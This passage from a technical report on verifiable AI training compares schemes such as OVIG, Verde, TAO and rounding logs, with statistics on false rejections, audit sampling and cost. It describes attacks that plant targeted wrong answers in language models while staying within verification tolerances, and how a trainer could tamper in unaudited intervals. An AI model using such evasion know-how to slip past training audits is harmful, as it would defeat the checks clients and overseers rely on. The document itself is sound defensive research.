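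*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* accepts a result if each coordinate is within a stated tolerance of its specified value, including an allowance for fixed-point error. This can bring the proof closer to the trainer's own arithmetic, but it proves only that the result is near the specified one. A proof of the GPU's actual floating-point operations would not need substitute arithmetic.

If the trainer converts the weights to another number format after training, the proof may no longer apply to the resulting model. For example, if the proven weights have a scale factor of $2^{16}$, any weight between −256 and 256 fits exactly into a 32-bit floating-point number, but converting to bf16 would change most of them. A client who has the proven weights can repeat the conversion and compare the results. If the weights are secret, the trainer would also have to prove that the conversion was correct.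 In both cases, the accuracy that matters is the converted model's.

### How to measure a small loss

If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ test items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. For the difference between two independent results, it is $0.3 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.83 points either way, so two models with identical scores could still differ in true accuracy by about 0.8 points. One run of each can't establish "no loss" to within 0.1 point. Shrinking the interval to 0.1 point either way would take about 690,000 test items for each model.

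CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so Srivastava and colleagues' ResNet-50 result is close to this example. The MobileNet results are no more precise. The reported accuracy losses are 0.7 points on flowers and 0.6 on cars. If Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used the standard test sets of 6,149 flowers and 8,041 cars, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.7 and 0.8 points, assuming independent results. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, which suggests that fixed-point arithmetic does some harm, but these figures are consistent with no loss and with a loss of more than a point.

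Testing both models on the same items gives a more precise answer, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only the ordinary model gets $u$ items right and only the verified model gets $v$ right, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{u+v-(u-v)^2/n}}{n}.$$

With 100 items of each kind out of 10,000, this is 0.14 points, a third of the figure for independent results. Readers could do this calculation if papers included $u$ and $v$ along with the two accuracies.

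This still covers only one training run of each kind. The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data and which units dropout switches off, so another seed gives another model. To measure that variation, the trainer should use several seeds and train both versions with each one, giving both the same amount of tuning. If $\bar d$ is the average difference over $R$ seeds and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, the confidence interval is

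$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. Pairing runs by seed should help most when verification changes only the rounding. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, a change of GPU moved the outputs about a twentieth as far as a change of data order did, so paired runs should remain fairly similar. An interval over seeds applies to the chosen test set, and a claim about new data must also allow for the choice of test items.

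Even with several seeds, a small, noisy experiment will often miss a real difference, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that there was no loss. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The client first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as harmless. It must do this before the experiment, because anyone who has seen the results can always find a margin wide enough to pass. The two versions count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. If the client cares only about losses, only the lower end of the interval has to lie within the margin.

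Suppose the margin is 0.1 point and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the average difference is exactly zero, the interval with ten seeds still reaches down to −0.12, so the test fails. Thirteen seeds would be just enough to pass. For an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.1 point when there is no loss, the trainer needs about 27 seeds, or 54 training runs. That many runs is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model, where the client may have to accept a wider margin or rely on tests with smaller models.

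### Why language models need several measures

The usual summary of a language model's performance is its average loss per token on held-out text, or its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to that loss. Srivastava and colleagues' GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 4.22, or a loss of 1.44. Increasing the loss by 0.01 would raise the perplexity to 4.26. Average loss uses every token and can detect small overall changes, but a large change in a rare skill can have little effect on it.

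For example, suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a calculation, and a change in the arithmetic used in training raises the loss on each of those tokens by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.001, but the model gives each correct digit only 37% of the probability it gave before. Tests of specific tasks, such as arithmetic, coding or answering questions, are more likely to reveal this. These tests have fewer items than the number of tokens used to measure the loss, so their scores are noisier and need the same paired comparisons. The scores can show accidental harm from verification but aren't a reliable check for deliberate tampering, which can leave the averages unchanged.

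The final scores are also weak evidence of training stability. Fixed-point arithmetic can make a run fail when a value becomes too large for its range or rounds to zero. The Adam optimizer, for example, keeps an average of squared gradients and divides each update by the square root of that average. If gradients are around 0.001, their squares are around 0.000001, which rounds to zero with a scale factor of $2^{16}$. Adam adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, but its usual value of $10^{-8}$ would also round to zero. A trainer would need a finer scale for these values or a different way to compute the update.

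A comparison of verification schemes on language models should include the loss throughout training and the number of runs that failed or needed a restart. Averaging only the successful runs would hide a method's instability. The test runs should also be long enough for rounding errors to build up, since a method that works for a short fine-tuning job may fail over a long pretraining run.

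## False rejections and missed cheating

If honest runs are bitwise reproducible, a verifier that compares hashes neither rejects honest training nor misses tampering in the steps it checks. A verifier that accepts any result within a tolerance can make either mistake.

### From one interval to a whole run

Let $f$ be the false rejection rate and $m$ the miss rate for a single interval that the verifier replays. In Proof-of-Learning and OVIG, one failed interval is enough to reject the run. If the verifier makes $q$ independent checks, it rejects an honest run with probability

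$$1-(1-f)^q.$$

| False rejections per interval | 25 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |

More checks, however, make missed cheating less likely. A dishonest run passes only if every tampered interval the verifier opens passes. If the verifier misses 10% of tampered intervals and opens three of them, all three pass only 0.1% of the time.

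Papers use different names for these errors and don't always specify which rate they report. *SciCheck* (2026) uses "false positive" for rejecting an honest run and "false negative" for accepting a cheating one, and counts both per run. Su and colleagues mostly report rates per interval and use "attack success rate" instead of "miss rate".

The formula above also assumes that failures are independent, but large rounding differences may cluster in one part of a run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* avoids this assumption by starting from a recorded honest run. If $H$ of its steps exceed the limit and the verifier checks each step with probability $p$, the run fails verification with probability $1-(1-p)^H$. For example, if two steps exceed the limit and each has a 10% chance of being checked, the run has a 19% chance of failing.

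A verifier can also tolerate a few failed checks. In *SciCheck*, the verdict depends on the share of steps that score above a threshold, so one unusual step doesn't necessarily cause an honest run to be rejected. With 100 checks and a false rejection rate of 0.1% per interval, allowing one failure reduces the chance of rejecting an honest run from 9.5% to about 0.5%. But it also allows a trainer to tamper with one interval and pass.

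### Setting a tolerance from honest runs

A verifier can start with a tolerance equal to the largest difference measured between honest replays on different hardware. If that maximum comes from $n$ honest intervals, and all the intervals are alike, the next honest interval exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$. After 100 intervals, this probability is about 1%, which is too high for a verifier that opens many intervals, so the limit is usually multiplied by a safety factor.

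A larger tolerance factor reduces false rejections but lets a dishonest trainer make larger changes without being caught. The best choice depends on how far apart honest and dishonest differences are. If the smallest harmful change is a thousand times larger than any rounding difference, a factor of three adds little risk of missing cheating. If honest and dishonest differences overlap, no tolerance avoids both false rejections and missed cheating.

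The calibration data can't be used to test how well the tolerance works, because the tolerance was chosen to fit them, so testing it requires new honest runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* includes only one run that can be used to estimate false rejections, because it was the only one that used a new random seed and took place after the researchers had fixed the parameters.

Even a test without any errors leaves some uncertainty. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound of

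$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero false rejections in 1,000 trials are consistent with a false rejection rate of up to 0.3%. The same calculation applies to missed cheating, but only for the kinds of cheating tested.

### One distance or many percentiles

Proof-of-Learning compares weights using a single distance, which can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose rounding shifts each of 24.9 million weights by $10^{-7}$. The Euclidean distance is then $10^{-7}\sqrt{24.9 \times 10^6}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Changing only one weight, by $5 \times 10^{-4}$, gives the same distance, although that change is 5,000 times the rounding shift. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later showed that Proof-of-Learning's tolerance lets forged records pass.

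OVIG sorts its gradient differences by size and checks 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. It does this for both absolute differences and differences relative to the size of the gradient, and an interval must stay within the boundary at all 46 points. A few very large differences show up in the highest percentiles even if the rest are tiny.

The difference between gradients also depends on how much a change in the weights affects the loss. If the claimed weights differ from the replayed ones by a small amount $\delta$, the gradients differ by roughly $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A change of a given size produces a large gradient difference in a sharply curved direction and almost none in a flat one. The check is therefore sensitive to changes that affect the loss on the chosen batch, but it can miss a change that matters only for other inputs.

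Su and colleagues prove that when OVIG's verifiers sample 200,000 of the 24.9 million coordinates, each percentile is within about 0.46 percentage points of the right rank, with 99% confidence. That margin is about 114,000 coordinates, so the guarantee doesn't cover differences confined to fewer. If only 100 coordinates differed, the sample would miss all of them about 45% of the time. This is less of a problem because tampering with weights usually affects many gradient coordinates, but sampling still weakens the check for differences confined to a few coordinates, where percentiles have their main advantage over a single distance.

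### Error bounds for single operations

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets tolerances for individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication. The method is meant for neural-network computation in general, but the experiments cover only forward passes, in which a finished model processes an input.

They use two kinds of tolerance. The first comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_i$ one after another, the rounding error in the sum is at most

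$$\gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k=\frac{ku}{1-ku},$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, or $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers, $\gamma_{n-1}$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$. This worst case requires all the rounding errors to push the sum in the same direction. If they are independent and average zero, a factor of about $4u\sqrt{n}$, here $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, is enough with more than 99.9% confidence.

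The second kind comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded percentiles of the differences for every operation, and multiplied the largest values by three. For the language models they tested, the measured differences were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

A trainer that knows the tolerance can make changes that stay just inside it, so random errors are a poor test of security. Yao and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and the thresholds. The attacker added small changes at many of the model's operations, chosen by an optimiser to push the model towards a wrong answer, and trimmed any change that exceeded the tolerance. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer. Its ranges cover five groups of target answers, sorted by how far they initially trailed the model's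 own answer.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Theoretical, independent errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured, safety factor of 1, 2 or 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case bound never rejects an honest result on hardware that follows the standard, but it is loose enough that an attacker could change many of BERT's answers without being detected. The measured thresholds blocked all 1,250 attacks on each model. The upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is therefore about 0.24% for each model, or somewhat higher because each input was used in five attacks, so the attacks were not independent.

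In the same experiment, failed attacks on the easiest targets for Qwen3-8B closed 4.2% of the gap to the wrong answer with a safety factor of 1, 7.9% with a factor of 2 and 11% with a factor of 3. Tripling the thresholds therefore let the attacker get more than twice as far. It had no measurable benefit, since none of 1,000 honest inputs led to a dispute even with a factor of 1. However, 1,000 inputs are too few to rule out a false rejection rate of 0.3%.

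Yao and colleagues only outline an extension to training, in which the parties would find the first bad step and then the faulty operation within it, as in Verde. The forward-pass results don't show that this would work. In those tests, rounding differences stayed roughly level from the first operation to the last, but they accumulate over training steps, and changes that are harmless in one pass might also accumulate.

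### How often OVIG rejects honest training

Su and colleagues calibrated OVIG's boundary on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. They tested Qwen3-4B, the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In each of seven set-ups, they calibrated the boundary on the first 100 steps, without a safety factor, and tested it on the next 3,000 honest steps.

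At most 0.433% of steps, or 13 out of 3,000, exceeded the boundary for relative differences. The highest rate for absolute differences was 0.2%. A step must pass both tests, and the published rates don't show how much the failures overlap, so the combined rate could be as high as 0.47%.

This is below the 1% one might expect from 100 calibration steps. One reason is that OVIG takes the largest difference separately for each coordinate, which gives a looser limit than any single calibration step. Another is that rounding differences were larger early in training, so a boundary based on the first steps was loose for later ones. That pattern might not hold for every job. For instance, if the learning rate starts very low and rises, the first steps may have unusually small differences.

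A second set of tests, with the safety factor of 3, checked whether a boundary from one set-up works for another. Each boundary came from 100 honest intervals, and the verifier applied it to 1,000 others.

| What differed between calibration and test | Honest verdicts | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers the trainer fine-tuned | 9,000 | 3 |
| Dataset | 4,000 | 11 |
| Maximum input length | 9,000 | 3 |
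| Verifier's GPU | 9,000 | 0 |

The totals include some cases where the two set-ups were the same. The reported average of 0.055% is 17 rejections in 31,000 verdicts. All 11 rejections in the dataset row came from applying a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems to Alpaca, a set of general instructions, where the rejection rate was 1.1%. A boundary calibrated on Alpaca caused no rejections on the mathematics problems. A client who changes the dataset should therefore recalibrate.

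The 31,000 verdicts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts would be, because Su and colleagues judged the same honest runs with several boundaries. There were at most 11 different runs of 1,000 intervals. In the input-length tests, all three rejections occurred in the same run, once with each boundary. All these intervals were also only one step long. For longer intervals, the evidence comes from the cheating tests, which included 800 honest intervals at each length and reported no rejections of them. The upper confidence bound on the false rejection rate is about 0.4% for any one such test.

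To calculate the trainer's deposit, Su and colleagues assume that an honest run has a 0.5% chance of rejection, which they call conservative. With 25 checks per run, this assumption requires a false rejection rate of at most 0.02% per interval. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 15,000 independent honest intervals without a failure. At the observed average rate of 0.055%, 25 independent checks would reject 1.4% of honest runs, and at a rate of 1.1% they would reject 24%.

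OVIG's committee might do better, because it rejects a run only if a majority of members do. If five members each had an independent 1.1% chance of error on an interval, a majority would be wrong about once in 75,000 intervals. But an unusual interval may cause several members to err at once, and the published rates are for individual verifiers, not committees.

### How well OVIG detects cheating

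The cheating tests covered four ways to deviate from the agreed training:

- leaving out one of the ten parts of a batch
- reusing a gradient from an earlier step
- computing in 16 bits and presenting the result as 32-bit
- altering the input, for example one token of a text or a tenth of an image

For each model and interval length, from 1 to 4,000 steps, Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals and checked all 1,000. They report that the verifier found every tampered interval. With 200 trials, the upper confidence bound on the rate of missed cheating is 1.5% for each combination of model, interval length and deviation. Combining the tests would give a lower bound, but it would apply only to this mix of deviations.

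These deviations were also easy to detect. In the one-step tests, the average difference was about 700 to 2.4 million times the boundary, depending on the model and deviation. More trials of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show what happens near the boundary.

Su and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who knows the rule. It tries to make the model give a chosen wrong answer by adding a second gradient to the honest one:

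$$G_{\text{attack}} = G_{\text{honest}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $G_{\text{target}}$ pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push, from 0 to 1. The attacker searches for the largest $\lambda$ that still passes verification and trains this way for 100 steps. For each model, the targets were 100 examples that it had answered correctly by the narrowest margins, and the wrong answer was its second choice. This favours the attacker, since these answers should be the easiest to change.

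Without verification, the attack changed 86% of the chosen answers for Qwen3-4B and all of them for ResNet-152 and BERT-large. When the attack was kept within OVIG's boundary so that it would always pass verification, it changed none, because the changes OVIG would miss were too small. With 100 targets per model, the upper confidence bound on this 0% is 3%. The figure measures how often attacks that pass verification alter the chosen answers, not how often OVIG misses an attack.

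For comparison, the table shows the share of answers the attacker could change in the same test while keeping the Euclidean distance between the weights within a limit.

| Steps per interval | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The distance limit has to grow with the interval, which lets an attacker deviate further without being caught. OVIG's figure was 0% for every model and interval length. The comparison doesn't seem to favour OVIG unfairly, because the distance limit was the largest honest distance with no safety factor, while OVIG's boundary included a factor of 3. However, the comparison tests only the choice of measure, not all of Proof-of-Learning, which also decides which intervals to replay.

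Su and colleagues tried two other methods on Qwen3-4B. One checks whether the model shows signs of having recently learned the declared examples, and the attacker could change 86% of the answers and still pass. The other compares the model's behaviour with that of six honestly trained copies, and the attacker could change 64%.

The attack on OVIG was simple, adjusting only the strength of one fixed push. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' tests could shape its changes to fit the thresholds, and a similar attack on OVIG might achieve more. The OVIG attack was also short. After 100 steps on Qwen3-4B, the median attack had closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the right and wrong answers. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would close 14% of the median gap, which might be enough to change the closest answers. The effect may not grow this way, and only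 a longer test could show whether it does.

### Why benchmark scores miss targeted changes

Su and colleagues tested whether benchmarks reveal such changes by training ResNet and Qwen3-4B for 10,000 steps and using 100 of those steps to attack each of ten chosen examples. All ten attacks succeeded on both models. None of the earlier attacks had worked within OVIG's boundary, but these were presumably not limited by it.

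| Measure | Honest training | With the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, top-1 accuracy | 93.14% | 93.06% |
| ResNet, top-5 accuracy | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, correct next token | 91.334% | 91.358% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole sequence correct | 4.5% | 4.0% |

A drop of 0.08 points in top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is eight images, well within the standard error of about 0.25 points. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose slightly on single tokens and fell by half a point on whole sequences. That fall could be a single sequence, since the percentages would fit a test of 200 sequences.

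Ten wrong answers can lower accuracy on a 10,000-item benchmark by at most 0.1 percentage points, and they have no direct effect if the benchmark doesn't include those inputs. To find a targeted change, a client would have to test the affected inputs, and it usually doesn't know which ones they are.

### Detection when the verifier opens only a sample

All of OVIG's detection results concern intervals that the verifier opens. Suppose a run has $K$ intervals, the trainer has tampered with $b$ of them, and the verifier opens $q$ at random. There are $\binom{K}{q}$ ways to choose the sample, and $\binom{K-b}{q}$ of them avoid every tampered interval. The chance of opening at least one tampered interval is therefore

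$$1-\frac{\binom{K-b}{q}}{\binom{K}{q}}.$$

For 500 intervals, of which the verifier opens 25, this gives the following results.

| Tampered intervals | Chance of opening at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 50 | 93% |

If the verifier misses tampering in a fraction $m$ of the tampered intervals it opens, its chance of detecting a single tampered interval falls from $q/K$ to $(q/K)(1-m)$. A miss rate of 10% would reduce this chance from 5% to 4.5%. With 50 tampered intervals, the chance of detecting at least one would fall from 93% to about 91%. In this example, detection depends far more on which intervals the verifier opens than on how reliably it checks them.

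The formula also applies to honest runs. If one honest interval out of 500 would fail because of unusual rounding, a verifier that opens 25 intervals has a 5% chance of rejecting the run. Opening more intervals increases the chance of rejecting an honest run at the same rate as the chance of catching a cheat.

Su and colleagues measured OVIG's 0% miss rate by checking every interval, but calculated its 14.3% overhead for a committee that opens only 25 out of 500. At that audit fraction, a trainer that tampers with one interval goes undetected 95% of the time, even if the committee never makes a mistake. By linear extrapolation from their figures, opening every interval would raise the overhead to about 280%.

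Sampling works best against a trainer that cheats to save computing time, because it has to cheat in many intervals to save much. A trainer that wants to plant a particular behaviour may need far fewer. The targeted attacks that succeeded without verification took only 100 steps, which fit within one interval of 2,000. If an attacker used a stronger push than the boundary allows but confined it to the last interval, an audit of 5% of intervals would usually miss it, and no later training would weaken the effect. OVIG relies on the threat of losing a deposit to deter a trainer that might take that risk.

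## Time to a verdict and growth to large training runs

How long a check takes depends on how much computing it needs, how many machines share the work, and any waiting period the scheme imposes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs. On 16,384 GPUs it would take about 25 minutes and use the same number of GPU-hours. An optimistic scheme may need no verification work if nobody challenges the result, but the client still has to wait until the period for objections ends.

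### Where the time goes

For a check that always takes place, the time to verdict is

$$T = t_{\text{start}} + t_{\text{fetch}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{dispute}}.$$

The time to a verdict begins with the wait until the check can start, which may last for the rest of the training run. The verifier then fetches the evidence, waits for free machines, replays the training or checks a proof, and exchanges messages with the trainer if they disagree.

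| Scheme | When the check can begin | What the client then waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | When the processor signs its record | A check of the signatures |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | After each step | The proof |
| OVIG | After the whole run | Download, replay and a vote |
| Verde | When both trainers have finished | Nothing if their hashes agree, otherwise a dispute |
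| Rounding logs | When the client calls in an auditor | A repeat of the run, then possibly a dispute |

The million-step run that Su and colleagues modelled for OVIG takes about 32.6 hours without verification. The trainer posts its Merkle root only at the end, so tampering in the first hour goes unnoticed for at least another 31 hours. Each committee member then downloads 4.53 GiB, which takes six or seven minutes at 100 megabits per second, and replays 50,000 steps. The replay takes 0.9 hours according to the published committee times, or 1.6 hours at the speed of the baseline run. The client could have a verdict about two hours after training ends, provided the members have free GPUs and already hold the base model. The 25 selected intervals are independent, so a member with 25 GPUs could replay them in about four minutes.

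An auditor with a rounding log can't split the run this way, because the trainer stores only hashes of the intermediate weights. Srivastava and colleagues found that the auditor took 11% longer per step than the trainer for ResNet-50 and 23% longer for GPT-2. At these rates, auditing a finished 30-day run on similar hardware would take 33 to 37 days. The auditor could finish much sooner by following the run as it happened, if the trainer sent its log continuously.

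### Checks during training

A verifier that checks random steps must wait until the trainer has committed to them, because a trainer that knew the choice beforehand could cheat in all the others. Checks during training therefore require the trainer to commit as it goes. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes a growing chain of hashes. The auditor signs the latest entry to close a segment and only then reveals which positions it wants to see.

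To answer, the trainer needs the weights from the chosen step. It keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 TB at 810 GB per step. The paper says such a run takes about 10 million GPU-hours. Spread over 16,384 GPUs and 100,000 steps, that is 22 seconds per step, so the auditor has about 37 minutes to ask about a step while its weights are still stored. For an older step, the trainer must either have kept the weights from every step, about 81,000 TB, or recreate them by replaying the training from an ordinary checkpoint.

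The 81 TB also covers only 16-bit weights, which are enough to re-run a forward pass. To re-run an Adam update, the trainer needs the two running averages and usually a 32-bit copy of the weights. Together these take 12 bytes per parameter, or 486 TB for 100 steps.

Queueing can take longer than any single proof. The suggested mix of 10,610 challenges for one run would take 1,024 GPUs about 160 hours to answer. If the auditor issued them all at the end, the last answer would arrive almost a week later.

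An auditor can check some claims without replaying the training or verifying a proof. A device that monitors traffic between machines can count the exchanges that each training step requires. If the trainer runs more steps than it declared, the count will be higher than expected, and an auditor enforcing a limit on total computation could notice this during the run.

### A dispute in Verde, round by round

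In the earlier example of a 10,000-step job with a checkpoint every 500 steps, the referee can find the error in five or six exchanges if the two trainers send different final hashes.

| Exchange | What both trainers send | What the referee finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hashes, one per 500 steps | The first 500 steps that end differently |
| 2 | 20 hashes, after re-running those 500 steps | The first 25 steps that end differently |
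| 3 | 25 hashes, after re-running those 25 steps | The disputed step |
| 4 | A hash for every operator in that step | The first operator that differs |
| 5 | The full record of that operator | Whether they disagree about structure, an input or an output |
| 6 | Proof of where an input came from, or the input values themselves | Which trainer is wrong |

A dispute about the graph's structure ends with the fifth exchange. The sixth either traces a disputed input to the starting checkpoint or an earlier operator, or gives the referee what it needs to recompute a disputed output.

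A dishonest trainer might give answers in the fourth exchange that contradict its answers in the first three. Arun and colleagues prevent this by making the hash of a step the root of a Merkle tree over that step's operator records. The operator hashes in the fourth exchange must reproduce the root that the trainer has already sent. The records include hashes of every operator's inputs and outputs, so a trainer has to hash activations and gradients as well as weights.

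Arun and colleagues don't time a complete dispute, but its main delays are easy to estimate. If a step takes 10 seconds, the original job takes 28 hours and the 525 repeated steps take 88 minutes. Hashing 45 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model with its Adam state, at 15 seconds each, adds 11 minutes. The messages are short, so cooperative trainers could finish the dispute in about two hours.

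A trainer that expects to lose has no reason to cooperate, so each answer needs a deadline. Srivastava and colleagues count a missed deadline as a failed audit. The deadline for the second exchange must be at least 83 minutes, the time an honest trainer needs to repeat 500 steps. With a deadline of one day per exchange, a dishonest trainer could stretch the dispute to nearly six days.

Longer runs need only a few more exchanges. With $k$ hashes per exchange, $L$ exchanges can single out one of $k^L$ steps, so three exchanges of 100 hashes are enough for a million steps, while binary search would take 20. The rounding-log scheme uses binary search, but both parties finish the run and build their trees before the search starts, so they don't have to repeat any training between messages. For its GPT-2 job of about 2,150 steps, with a hash every five steps, the search takes about nine rounds.

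More trainers can also delay the verdict. If eight trainers return eight different results, the referee has to settle seven disputes. In a knockout tournament, several disputes can run at once, so all seven take three rounds.

### How long to allow for objections

*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) reports that optimistic systems on blockchains often allow several days for objections. Challenges and replies must be recorded on the blockchain, and congestion or hostile participants can delay them. If the period were short, a dishonest party could win by delaying an honest challenger's messages.

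None of the training schemes has a recommended challenge period. Su and colleagues mention challenge windows as part of the standard settlement process but don't set a length. Srivastava and colleagues let the client call in an auditor whenever it becomes suspicious, so acceptance is never final unless the contract sets a date.

For training, the period must also leave time to find something to object to:

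$$T_{\text{objection}} \ge t_{\text{fetch}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{replay}} + t_{\text{post}},$$

where $t_{\text{post}}$ is the time needed to get the challenge recorded. An auditor who needs 33 days to repeat a run can't use a seven-day objection period. Such a period makes sense only if challengers follow the training as it happens or replay many intervals in parallel from saved checkpoints. OVIG depends less on it because its committee always replays a sample.

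Akbari Nodehi and colleagues say cryptographic proofs offer fast finality, because a verifier can decide as soon as it receives the proof. But the client must also wait for the trainer to produce the proof, which can take far longer than several days.

### Which decisions can wait

The client can stop a bad run only if a verdict arrives before training ends. At \$2 per GPU-hour, 16,384 GPUs cost about \$33,000 an hour, so waiting seven hours for a full-step proof could waste about \$230,000 if the proof fails. OVIG's audits come too late to save any of the training cost. In Verde, the client could spot a disagreement early if both trainers sent their checkpoint hashes during the run instead of at the end.

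Payment can wait longer for a verdict. In OVIG's modelled run with a 5% audit, the trainer's required deposit is about \$493, so locking it up for another week would cost little.

A client that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it should wait for the final decision. If it instead runs the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off after a bad verdict, so it might accept the risk of launching before the objection period ends.

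### The largest workloads so far

The table includes tests of complete checks and tests of only one part of a scheme. "Projected" means researchers calculated the result from smaller measurements.

| Scheme | Parameters in the model | Parameters trained | Training steps | GPUs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs, Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million (GPT-2) | All | About 2,150 | Three types | Measured |
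| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | 1 billion (Llama) | All | Not stated | 1 | Slowdown measured |
| RepOps, Arun and colleagues | 8 billion (Llama) | LoRA matrices | Not stated | 1 | Slowdown measured |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | 4 billion (Qwen3) | 24.9 million | 3,000 honest steps | Ten types | False rejections measured |
| OVIG, Su and colleagues | 4 billion (Qwen3) | 24.9 million | 1 million | RTX 4090 | Cost projected |
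| Zero-knowledge proof, Sun and colleagues | 10 million | All | 1 | 1 | Measured |
| Zero-knowledge proof, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion (OPT) | LoRA matrices | 1 | 1 | Measured |
| Sampled proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 7 billion (Llama) | All | Not stated | 8 | Slowdown from determinism measured |
| Sampled proofs, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion (Llama) | All | 100,000 | 16,384 | Projected |
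| Attested hardware, Confidential.ai | 43 billion | Not stated | Not stated | 8 | Slowdown measured |

Su and colleagues also tested one boundary with about a billion trained parameters. Their cheating tests used up to 1,000 intervals of 4,000 steps each. Running all four million steps would take about 130 hours at the speed of the modelled run, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they ran them all. Jia and colleagues trained image classifiers for 78,000 steps, though these models were far smaller than current language models.

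None of these tests combines full training of a billion-parameter model, thousands of steps, several GPUs and a verdict. The two measured tests on eight GPUs show how much the trainer slows down but don't include a verifier checking the run. The largest model whose full training a verifier has replayed from start to finish has 117 million parameters, about 1/3,500 of the 405 billion in the projection.

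### Which costs grow

| What gets larger | Costs that grow with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Checkpoints, the time to hash them, and downloads |
| Layer outputs | Rounding logs and commitments to intermediate values |
| Steps | Stored checkpoints, complete replay and step-by-step proofs |
| Verifiers | Total replay and data transfer |
| GPUs | Communication, encryption and hardware faults |

The work of verification can grow without adding overhead, because the training itself grows too. A training step does work roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the batch, but the size of a checkpoint depends only on the parameters. Larger batches therefore reduce the overhead of hashing checkpoints. They don't reduce the overhead of committing to layer outputs, because the amount of data to hash rises in proportion to the batch. For the 405-billion-parameter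 model, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count about 35 GB of values to hash for every 2,048 tokens.

The number of steps matters less when the verifier checks only a sample of them, if the trainer cheats on a fixed share of the steps. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* calculates that 3,200 random samples give a 96% chance of finding a false record when 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. But if the trainer tampers with only one interval, the verifier has to open more intervals in a longer run to have the same chance of finding it.

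Adding verifiers increases the total work, but the verifiers can replay at the same time. A five-member committee needs only three matching votes, so one slow member need not delay the verdict.

Hardware faults could cause problems in large training runs that small tests don't reveal. Silent data corruptions are hardware errors that change a value without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a job of 1,000 GPU-hours will probably have none, but a run of 10 million would have 100 to 1,000. If each falls in a different step of a 100,000-step run, they affect 0.1 to 1% of steps. A verifier that compared 100 random steps bit for bit would then have a 10 to 63% chance of checking at least one affected step.

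The problem is worse for Verde, because two honest trainers on a run of this size would almost certainly end with different hashes, and the referee would reject whichever made the first error. The accepted result would probably contain errors too. Trainers would have to detect and repeat faulty steps during the run, or the scheme would need a rule for tolerating them. Such a rule would have to distinguish real faults from tampering made to look like them, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem.

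### Getting the same bits from many GPUs

On one GPU, RepOps's relative overhead falls as matrices get larger, but it doesn't always fall as whole models get larger. With several GPUs, the order of additions also depends on how they combine their results. Adding eight partial sums in a ring can give different bits from adding them in a tree. A verifier with fewer GPUs would have to divide the sums as the trainer did and add them in the same order. Arun and colleagues think that RepOps could control this order too, but leave it to future work.

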